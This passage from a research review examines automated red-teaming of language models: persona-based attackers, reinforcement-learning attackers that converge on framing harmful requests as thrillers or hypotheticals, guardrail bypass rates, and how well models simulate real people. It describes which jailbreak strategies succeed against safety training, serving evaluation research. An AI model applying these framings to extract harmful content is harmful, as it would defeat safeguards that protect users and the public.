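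A separate study suggests that PCAP's judge, GPT-OSS 120B, scores somewhat generously. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had six models score the same 477 answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale. GPT-OSS 120B gave the top score to 71% of them, more than any other judge, while GPT-5.1 gave it to 49%. The study used different attacks and a different rubric, so its figures can't be used to correct PCAP's ASR, but an independent judge would have been better.

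Morasso and colleagues also tried PCAP's messages on two guardrails, which are classifiers that screen messages for harmful requests. Of the 437 messages from Llama that had worked on the target, 418 got past Llama Guard 3 and 379 got past Granite Guardian 3.3. Morasso and colleagues think this suggests that many models share weaknesses. That may be right, but the messages could also have got through because the rewording had made them nearly harmless. Having people check the answers to these 437 messages would help decide between the two explanations.

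### Other attackers with personas

PCAP's ablation suggests that strategies determine whether an attack succeeds, while personas add more versions of it. Several other recent systems use personas, and some of their results are relevant to this.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-turn attacker. For each goal, GPT-4o writes up to 50 plans, each with a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of the conversation. The personas for one goal might include a film director, a forensic psychologist and a retired fire chief. Another model carries out the plans in conversations of up to seven turns, and rewrites a message if a judge's score drops. X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024.

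The plans for a goal were more varied than the messages the attacker model actually sent, scoring 0.702 and 0.466 respectively for diversity on a scale based on embedding distance. Plans and messages are different kinds of text, which could explain some of the drop, but an earlier method called ActorAttack scored about the same on both, at 0.278 and 0.288. Personas as different as a film director and a fire chief probably say rather similar things, so the range of personas in a simulated red team may overstate the variety of its attacks.

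X-Teaming's results can't confirm or refute PCAP's division of labour. When Rahman and colleagues raised the number of plans from 10 to 40, the attack success rate against a small safety-trained Llama model rose from 70.7% to 97.6%. But each new plan brought a new persona, a new approach and another chance to succeed, so the effects of the three can't be separated.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those extra chances help. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, first with up to 50 exchanges per goal and then with at most 10 and no restarts. With the smaller budget, X-Teaming's ASR fell by 16 to 31 points, depending on the target. The ASR of Crescendo, which follows a single fixed strategy of gradual escalation and has no pool of personas, changed by 5 points or less. X-Teaming's ASR with the larger budget also fell by 11 to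 19 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the successes on which three judges agreed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the control that PCAP lacks. They gave Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message writers the same rules for revising messages and restarting, then repeated the attacks. X-Teaming's writer got a new plan from its pool for every run, while Crescendo's kept the same strategy, with the model's randomness turned up so that each conversation differed. Crescendo reached a high attack success rate sooner, but the two ended about equal. They conclude that an explicit pool of strategies isn't always necessary. If the same holds for PCAP, some of what its personas add could come from simply running the search again. The experiment measured success, though, and repeated runs of one strategy may still find fewer kinds of weakness.

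The closest thing to a replication is Chen and colleagues' multi-turn attacker, which has one component that selects persuasion tactics and another that invents a situation, including who is asking and why. Against GLM-4.7, a Chinese model from 2025, the full system succeeded on 75.0% of 80 goals. Without the invented situation, it succeeded on 68.8%, or five fewer goals. Removing one family of tactics lowered the success rate much more, to 56.2%. Like the PCAP ablation, this suggests that an attack's success depends more on strategy than on identity.

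When Chen and colleagues removed only the persona and kept the rest of the situation, the ASR rose slightly, to 78.8%, a change well within the range of chance. But depending on the turn, a quarter to nearly half of the invented situations still described who was asking, because the model had filled in that detail from the context. This is a general difficulty with testing personas, because an attack written without one may still imply one. A request for help with a chemistry lesson, for example, implies a teacher or a student.

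Deng and colleagues' results also fit the view that strategy matters more, since the personas with the highest ASR were the ones whose descriptions contained attack strategies. But the evidence for this view comes mainly from one attacker model in PCAP and one target in Chen and colleagues' study. No other study covered here replicates PCAP's other finding, that personas produce more successful attacks. Chen and colleagues' study can't test that finding because its search stops at the first success for each goal.

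These studies measure how personas affect the attack but don't test whether the personas are believable. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does assess realism. It tests chatbots in conversations of up to six turns with simulated users, each with a persona and a hidden adversarial goal. To choose a model to play these users, the researchers had five of their own experts rate six candidates for realism from 1 to 10, without knowing which model was which, and selected Claude Sonnet 5. The ratings measure how real the users seemed to five experts, but testing whether they behave like real users would require conversations with real users.

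## Experiments in which trained attackers narrow

PersonaTeaming and PCAP save their best messages but do not change the attacker model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that messages like the successful ones become more likely. This produces much stronger attackers, but they tend to repeat themselves. Perez and colleagues' attacker, for example, kept asking about invisibility.

### How success crowds out variety

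Several recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps for each goal:

1. The attacker model writes several attacks, for example 16.
2. The target answers each one, and the judge turns each answer into a reward, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. A program calculates each attack's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
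4. The program makes the words of above-average attacks more likely and those of below-average attacks less likely.

If *r*ᵢ is the reward of attack *i*, then:

advantage of attack *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose an attacker sends the bookshop's chatbot 16 messages about the colonel's murder. Two ask for the last chapter as a play and get the ending, and the other 14 fail. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. The next batch will contain more requests for plays. Once all 16 messages succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't push the attacker to try anything else.

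An equally good idea can lose out simply because the attacker seldom tried it at the start. Suppose plain requests never work, while the play and the copy-editor story each work half the time. In the simplest model of this training, the attacker has one adjustable weight for each kind of message. With *p*ᵢ as the share of messages of kind *i*, *s*ᵢ as their success rate and *s* as the overall success rate:

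change in weight *i* is proportional to *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *s*)

The play and the copy-editor story have the same *s*ᵢ, but the attacker uses the play more often, so the play's weight grows faster. The table shows how the shares change during training.

| Stage | Plain requests | Play | Copy-editor story | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Early | 58% | 38% | 4% | 21% |
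| Middle | 18% | 78% | 4% | 41% |
| Late | 5% | 92% | 2% | 47% |

The play starts four times as common as the copy-editor story and ends almost forty times as common, though it never works better. Chance can widen the gap further because an attacker learns only from the messages it sends. At the start, about 74% of groups of 16 messages would contain a play, but only 28% would contain the copy-editor story.

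*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same explanation for reinforcement learning in general. It also points out that a heavier penalty for departing from the original model preserves variety but makes attacks less successful, because that model may not be good at attacking.

### The drift towards thrillers

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., June 2026), from Microsoft, reports training attackers with AdvGRPO, a version of GRPO. The attackers were three small open Qwen models, trained against GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model well behind the strongest models of December 2026. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of goals for which a separate classifier judged the target's answer harmful.

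Training raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's ASR on held-out AdvBench goals from 23% to 79% with a single message, and from 59% to 90% in conversations of up to five turns. A smaller reasoning model rose from 0% to 79%; before training, its reasoning had led it to decline the task. Against three small models it had not encountered in training, the 14-billion-parameter attacker reached an ASR of 69% to 78% with single messages.

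Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models that had their safety training removed but were not trained to attack. Eight of the ten set-ups had an ASR below 25% on the same goals. A model that agrees to play a criminal may therefore still be a poor attacker.

The trained attacker succeeded mostly by presenting each request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety with two methods that act on token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word or piece of a word. One adds a reward for uncertainty in the first five tokens, where they expected the attacker to settle on a strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales each update so that entropy stays roughly constant. They trained three otherwise identical single-turn attackers and had each write eight attacks per test goal.

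| | No entropy control | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward made the wording more varied but lowered ASR by about ten points. A slightly larger reward made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy stable and changed little else. This makes sense because a model can have high entropy over which adjective to put before "thriller" and still write a thriller every time.

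With the entropy reward, the attacker also set its requests in documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy projects. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider these superficial variations on one idea, a harmless fictional or professional setting. That is debatable, since an attacker posing as a consultant who is preparing a security course is also claiming authority. They read samples and didn't count strategies, so the experiment shows that the attacks remained similar but doesn't measure how similar.

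One part of the reward in their set-up measures how well a message follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions, which could narrow the attacks even without GRPO. The comparison also has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't measure how much variety training removed.

### Measuring the loss from the starting point

Tava, also at Microsoft, addressed both questions in November 2026. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and its instructions described no strategies. For each update, the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. After every two attacker updates, the target, Phi-4-mini, was trained to refuse some of the attacks that had worked on it. Each of the three runs repeated this cycle 12 times.

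To measure the loss of variety, Tava defined Attack Diversity Retention (ADR). If *d*(*b*) is the mean cosine distance between an attacker's messages for goal *b*, then:

ADR = sum of *d*(*b*) for the trained attacker ÷ sum of *d*(*b*) for the untrained attacker

An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it. Because ADR compares only messages for the same goal, a varied list of goals can't make a repetitive attacker look diverse. Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval for its ADR fell below 0.75 while the attacks still worked.

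The table gives the results for runs 1, 2 and 3 in order. First-attempt success is the share of 26 goals for which the attacker's first message worked against the original target.

| | ADR | ADR, matched for length | First-attempt success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 1.29, 0.86, 0.99 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.89, 0.99 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
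| Round 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.72 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

By the end, all three attackers had lost nearly two fifths of their spread and met the criterion, but they didn't narrow steadily. The attacker in run 1 was 41% more varied after one update than before training, and the attacker in run 2 was 66% more varied after two. The invented bookshop attacker goes through a similar phase, when it makes fewer plain requests but hasn't yet converged on the play. A short training run could therefore make it look as if reinforcement learning increases variety.

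Length explains part of the decline. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer messages tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared messages of similar length, the final loss was 28% to 32% instead of 37% to 39%. The confidence intervals for these matched values all stayed below 1, but they all extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion on the matched values. The matching is rough, because in two runs most of the trained attackers' messages fell into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

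The attackers still wrote many different sentences. After training, between 13% and 21% of pairs were near-duplicates, up from at most 4.5% before. With eight attempts, each attacker beat the original target on all 26 goals, so the narrowing did no harm in a stress test of that target. It would matter against a target that had learned to recognize the framing the attackers used most.

### One favourite strategy replaces another

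Tava also labelled the successful attacks by strategy family. The last row of this table is the normalized entropy, calculated from the unrounded shares.

| Family | Untrained (20 successes) | First three updates (541) | Last three updates (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Format transformation | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Contextual manipulation | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Instruction override | 30% | 17% | 8% |
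| Role play | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Authority claims | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Normalized entropy | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, grew from nothing to 63% of successes. This agrees with AdvGRPO's thrillers, even though the target was different and nobody had suggested a strategy to the attacker. But the untrained attacker's successes were already concentrated in one family. About two thirds of them asked for the material in another format, such as a list or a translation. Training mostly replaced one favourite with another, and the pooled mix ended up slightly more even than it began. (With only 20 successes, the starting figure is very rough.)

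The individual runs suggest the same. Only the attacker in run 1 clearly concentrated on fewer families, with its entropy falling to between 0.29 and 0.38 in the last four updates. The other two attackers stayed within their earlier ranges. All three narrowed in that their messages for any one goal became more alike, but the evidence that they lost whole strategies is much weaker.

This mix looks unlike the one people use. Role play is prominent in the jailbreaks that people post online and in the chatbot logs that *WildTeaming at Scale* analysed, but it made up only about 2% of the trained attackers' late successes. Authority claims made up almost none. Neither had been common before training, so reinforcement learning mostly failed to develop them rather than removing them. The labels and targets differ from those in the human collections, so the comparison is rough. Still, a reward for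 beating Phi-4-mini doesn't encourage an attacker to move towards the human mix.

Tava stopped the experiment early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold. This may have exaggerated the decline, because ADR can recover, as it did in run 1 when it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The experiment also has a single training arm, with no version that kept the target fixed or left out the adjustments meant to stabilize learning, so it can't show which part of the procedure caused the narrowing. No human checked the strategy labels, which come from the same embedding model as ADR.

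### Why self-play seems to give the opposite result

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that training made their attacker slightly more varied. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model both as the attacker, which rewrites a request, and as the target, which answers the rewritten version. Half of the original requests are harmless, and for those the attacker wins if the target refuses.

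Self-play starting from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training raised the diversity score from 0.832 to 0.866. Like ADR, this score measures how different the attacks' embeddings are, so the two results appear to conflict.

The measures differ, however, because Liu and colleagues seem to compare attacks that began from different requests. Their distances are far larger than the 0.22 to 0.24 that Tava found between an untrained attacker's messages for the same goal, although the embedding models also differ. An attacker that turned every request into a thriller could score well on Liu and colleagues' measure, because a thriller about forgery is not much like one about poisoning. So the increase of 0.034 is compatible with a loss of variety within each goal.

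The paper's headline figure, a 17.8% gain in diversity from self-play, is relative to an attacker that had narrowed while training against a fixed target. Relative to the untrained model, the gain is about 4%.

As further evidence of novelty, Liu and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The untrained model's perplexity was 8.6 on its own attacks and 20.0 on those from self-play. This shows that the attacks changed, but repeating a single odd template in every attack could also raise perplexity.

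Liu and colleagues' comparison of strategies is more convincing. They had GPT-4o label about 250 attacks from each trained attacker with the 35 tactics from *WildTeaming at Scale*. The attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic, setting the request in a detailed story, in 86% of its attacks. Three tactics each accounted for 24% to 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks. The self-play attacker's effective number of strategies, an entropy-based count like the Vendi score, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. They give no such figures for the untrained model, so self-play may have preserved variety that the model already had.

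The difference between these two attackers probably comes from training. Liu and colleagues didn't use GRPO. Their algorithm takes one attack per request and compares it with the rest of the batch, so attacks on the same goal don't compete directly. The attacker that faced a fixed target still narrowed, which suggests that avoiding GRPO isn't enough to prevent narrowing. Self-play differed in that the target learned to resist whatever the attacker was doing.

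Tava's target also learned, but perhaps too slowly to force the attackers to look for new strategies. Their typical success rate against the current target rose from 4% over the first three updates to 40% over the last three, so the framing they used most kept working. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the target gradually came to win nearly every time, so the attacker's old strategies would have stopped working. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would train the same attacker against targets that learn at different speeds, then measure variety within each goal and count strategies before and after training.

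### Rewarding variety

A more direct remedy is to reward the attacker for being different as well as successful. Hong and colleagues keep every attack from training and add a bonus for new ones that differ from them, so repeating an attack becomes less rewarding each time. One part of the bonus measures difference with Self-BLEU and another with embedding distance. They also reward randomness, but found that randomness alone barely widened the range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a similar experience two years later.

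When GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, was both attacker and target, the novelty bonus greatly increased variety in wording and meaning while drawing about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning. Against models that follow instructions, such as Dolly-7B, it increased both variety and the number of toxic replies. But Hong and colleagues measured variety with much the same scores they had rewarded, so they could not have detected an attacker that applied the same trick to new topics.

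*DiveR-CT*, which builds on this work, reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage diversity at first but weaken as training continues. One likely reason is that the collection of past attacks keeps growing. After 10,000 attacks, a hundred copies of a new one make up only about 1% of the collection, so the attacker can repeat it many times before it stops counting as novel.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI designed a reward that targeted the attacker's strategy in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first had a language model generate many goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. An attacker trained on these goals looked diverse by the usual measures, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found that it often relied on a small set of tactics.

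They therefore let the attacker make several attempts in a row, showed it its previous attempts, and rewarded attacks that succeeded and differed from the earlier ones in style or tactics. These attacks were effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier methods, for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the target reads. The reward encourages the right kind of variety, but it can only be as good as its measure of style. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding to AdvGRPO a similar reward for new strategies.

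Novelty rewards leave the attacker to find its own alternatives. Wang and colleagues assign them. Their method divides eleven attack styles among four GPT-2 attackers, and each attacker practises only its own. The reward for an attack is:

reward = P(unsafe answer) × P(assigned category of harm) × P(assigned style)

Judge models estimate the probabilities. If the category is certain, an attack with a 90% chance of an unsafe answer but a 10% chance of having the assigned style earns 0.09. One with a 50% chance of an unsafe answer and an 80% chance of having the assigned style earns 0.40. An attacker assigned slang therefore can't improve its reward much by writing thrillers. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles according to which style each attacker produces most.

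This is how their attackers filled almost the whole grid of styles and harms. Wang and colleagues also trained an attacker with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, without a reward for variety. It covered 58%, 58% and 68% of the grid against the three targets, compared with 60%, 69% and 73% for the same kind of attacker before reinforcement learning. This is further evidence of narrowing, with different models and a different algorithm, though the loss was small against two of the three targets.

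The number of specialists seems to matter less than the styles assigned to them. Against Gemma-2-9B, two attackers covered 96% of the grid and eight covered 98%. In a simpler experiment, several attackers without assigned styles did worse than attackers with assigned styles. The method restored variety in both strategy and goal, but only within the eleven styles that people had listed.

Zymet and colleagues do not train the attacker model. In Adaptive Instruction Composition, a network with as few as 2,201 adjustable weights chooses what the attacker should try. For each of 500 random pairings of a request with a tactic, the network estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a score at random from that range. The attacker receives the pairing with the highest score. Uncertain pairings sometimes score highest, so the search keeps exploring. The system never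 reuses a pairing that has succeeded.

Against Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, 8.8% of 10,000 attacks succeeded when the system chose pairings at random. A cautious version of the network raised this to 15.5%, while the average similarity between successful attacks barely changed (0.262 and 0.265). A version that favoured proven pairings reached 45.0%, but the similarity rose to 0.352. Optimizing for success thus narrowed the attacks even though the attacker model did not change. A tester can reverse this narrowing by adjusting one setting, whereas a trained attacker may need retraining.

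Giving the attacker three tactics at a time also helped preserve variety. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the average similarity between the more aggressive version's successful requests fell from 0.240 to 0.170, close to the 0.159 for random choice. Successes also fell, from 5,579 to 3,711. The method continues to use a broad range of requests and tactic descriptions. Its tactics come from people, but the network learns which ones work, not how often people use them.

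### Training under many personas

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest another remedy, training the attacker under several different sets of instructions, but they didn't try it. Personas would be a natural choice for those instructions, but Tava, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues didn't train with personas either, and PersonaTeaming and PCAP use personas without training the attacker model.

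GRPO could be adapted quite easily to calculate the average reward separately for each persona. A schoolboy's plea would then be compared only with the schoolboy's other messages, not with a strategist's better ones. This would protect weak attackers, much as separate searches do in PCAP. But all the personas would still share one model. If it learned to write thrillers as the strategist because they work, it would probably start writing them as the schoolboy too, and a reward for success alone would encourage this.

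The reward would therefore need a term for staying in character, like Wang and colleagues' term for the assigned style, but character is harder to judge. A language model can tell fairly easily whether a message uses slang, but deciding whether a fifteen-year-old would have written it requires knowing how fifteen-year-olds attack chatbots. If the judge had none of their messages to compare with, training would teach the attacker to match the judge's stereotype of a fifteen-year-old more consistently.

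## Whether a model can play someone of another background or skill level

A persona can make an attack more realistic only if the attacker model can predict how the person described would behave. Most research on this concerns ordinary people who answer surveys or talk to customer service, not people who attack chatbots. Evidence that models fail to simulate ordinary people applies to attackers better than evidence that they succeed. If a model can't reproduce how ordinary people differ on subjects widely discussed online, such as politics and family life, it will probably do no better with attackers, who leave less text behind and often hide. But a model that predicts someone's views on religion may still be poor at predicting how that person would trick a chatbot, which also takes skill and persistence. Attackers are also unusual, so a model could simulate the average person accurately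 and still simulate attackers poorly.

### Speaking for a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested the simplest kind of persona, a single demographic label. They told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer open-ended questions as someone with one of 16 identities, such as a Black man, a Baby Boomer or a person with impaired vision. The questions covered topics such as immigration and what life is like for the group. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States, some of whom answered as themselves while others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

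For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. On the question about daily life, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) for people with impaired vision, and in 23 of 24 for White people. When one model had to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

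Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the training data. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and when it does mention a group, the writer is often an outsider. Using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of group labels usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members. The problem may be worse for criminals. Journalists, novelists and security companies probably write most of the text that calls someone a fraudster, so a model asked to play one could easily imitate a character from a crime novel.

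All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, the two GPT models tended to take only three of five possible positions. One of the four was an "uncensored" model whose training data left out moralizing answers, and its answers were also too uniform, so safety training isn't the only cause. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

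A tester who only wants varied answers doesn't need demographic labels. On three of the four models, random personas with details such as a cat named George produced the widest range of answers, and on the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. This variety is useful for a stress test, but it is little evidence that the personas behave like the people they describe. Giving personas different star signs can add variety even if star signs make no difference to how real people attack chatbots.

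Current models are fairly good at predicting group averages. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, got the direction of differences between groups right about 83% and 81% of the time. But group averages are fairly easy to guess. On one set of unseen questions, using the national result for every group gave a total variation distance of 0.056 from the real answers. A model the researchers trained for the task reduced this only to 0.045, which suggests that most of what such a simulation gets right is what the groups have in common.

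### From a short description to a two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. They also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

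*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites the study's best-known result, that simulations built from the interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the real person on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

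| What the answer is based on | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

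The short paragraph is the closest equivalent to the personas in PersonaTeaming and PCAP, and it did no better than always giving the most popular answer. Going by the table, always giving the most popular answer would also score 75% on the measure used for the 85% figure.

Demographic details hardly changed the model's answers. A simulation given these details agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 75% of the time. A simulation given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). The useful part of the interview seems to be its content rather than the person's way of speaking, because a bullet-point summary (68.7%) did almost as well as the transcript. A random fifth of the interview also did almost as well (67.1%). A tester might therefore need less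 than two hours with each person, but would still need facts about real individuals.

Even when simulations of individuals are accurate, the simulated population can be distorted. With demographic details alone, the simulated answers had only 0.70 times the standard deviation of the real ones. Interviews and surveys raised this to 0.87. A narrower spread mainly reduces the number of unusual people. Suppose inventiveness among attackers follows a bell curve, and a tester is interested in the 2.3% who are at least two standard deviations above average. If a simulation has the right average but 0.70 times the spread, only 0.2% of its attackers are that inventive, so about nine in ten of the group are missing. At 0.87, about half are missing.

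The economic games are closer to attacking than a survey is, because participants had to act on incentives instead of reporting an opinion. The interviews didn't help predict choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interview and survey answers combined, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulated players chose closer to the options that earn the most money than real people did, and more information about the individuals didn't correct this. Simulated attackers may also act more rationally than real ones, who do things like copy a friend's joke or give up for lunch.

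In the psychology experiments, effects were also larger among simulated people than in the human sample, typically eight times as large when the simulations used demographic details and about five times as large when they used interviews and surveys. If this holds for attackers, simulated personas could differ much more in how they respond to a refusal than real people would.

A newer model isn't necessarily better at simulating people. Park and colleagues note that the much older GPT-4o, unlike Opus 5.5, lost little of the spread in answers when it had only demographic details. In an equivalent study of attackers, researchers would interview people who attack chatbots, build a simulation from each interview, and compare its attacks with the ones that person writes next. Interviews by Inie and colleagues show that such people are willing to talk.

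### The same few ideas

A tester who uses several models instead of one may not get much more variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a product description, 50 times each. A model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

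These numbers are far above the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but random pairs mostly answer different requests and so have no reason to be alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The low end of the range between models is therefore about what we would expect if the models had different ideas. Some of the effect remains after this correction, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that random pairs are only a reference for the scale.

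Neither paper compares the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This doesn't show that models are less imaginative than people, because people have made the same comparison since antiquity and nobody knows what share would make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small group of crowdworkers, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Anyone who now pays crowdworkers for a human reference set of attacks has the same problem.

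They also tested prompts that might increase variety. The most effective was a one-line persona, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, which counts independent directions of variation much as the Vendi score does, from 44 to 120. But when another model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted, but the share that couldn't be sorted roughly doubled, so all of these counts are uncertain. A persona can evidently make texts look almost three times as varied while adding few new ideas, if any. Persona-conditioned attacks that look varied by their embeddings may also contain few new ideas.

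Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the sameness to the people who rate answers during training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences makes typical answers more likely. A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model originally gives an answer with probability *p*, raters add a bonus of *α* ln *p* for familiarity, and training penalizes departures from the original model with strength *β*. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the probabilities after training are:

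new probability is proportional to *p*^(1 + *α*/*β*)

In the bookshop example, suppose an attacker model originally made plain requests 60% of the time, claimed authority 30% of the time and asked for a play 10% of the time. If *α* equals *β*, training squares these shares and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. Requests for a play nearly disappear, although nobody disliked them. This happens before anyone trains the model to attack, so the model may already have narrowed before the narrowing that Tava and others measured.

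The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, so that it has to describe a range of answers instead of producing the most typical one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

The probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers in one go. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the range and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The main benefit may come from letting the model see the answers it has already given. The probabilities could still provide an easy test of how faithful simulated attackers are. A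 tester could ask a model what share of customers would use each strategy and compare the reply with the shop's logs.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Tests of customer-service agents, like red teaming, require someone to get a result from an AI over several messages. In τ-bench, a widely used test, one language model plays an airline or retail customer and another handles the request. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead. The people had the same 165 tasks, instructions and agent (GPT-5.2) as 31 simulated customers.

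To compare behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculated how often simulated customers (*M*) and people (*H*) did certain things, and combined each pair of rates into a score:

agreement = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

The score is 100 if the rates are equal. The table shows four of the rates for GPT-4o as the customer and the agreement calculated from them.

| Share of customer messages that ... | People | GPT-4o | Agreement |
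|---|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

When things went wrong, real people got angry, while simulated customers tended to politely try something else. The bookshop's angry customers would likewise be hard to simulate, because they repeat their request more rudely, whereas a model playing them would probably try a new approach.

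Simulated customers also tended to give all the necessary details at the start, which made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. In red teaming, a failure rate measured with such users would also be wrong, but it could be too high or too low, since politeness might help an attack or weaken it.

Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores for behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into one index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models didn't reliably score higher. The behavioural scores compare average rates, so a thousand identical simulated customers could get full marks if each was polite in 15.3% of messages, the human average. The index may therefore understate how much variety the simulators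 lack.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving GPT-5-mini a better persona, based on their findings about real customers. In a test on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the simulation got worse overall, with the index falling from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, and another prompt might do better. Still, most red-teaming personas are not based on such evidence about real people.

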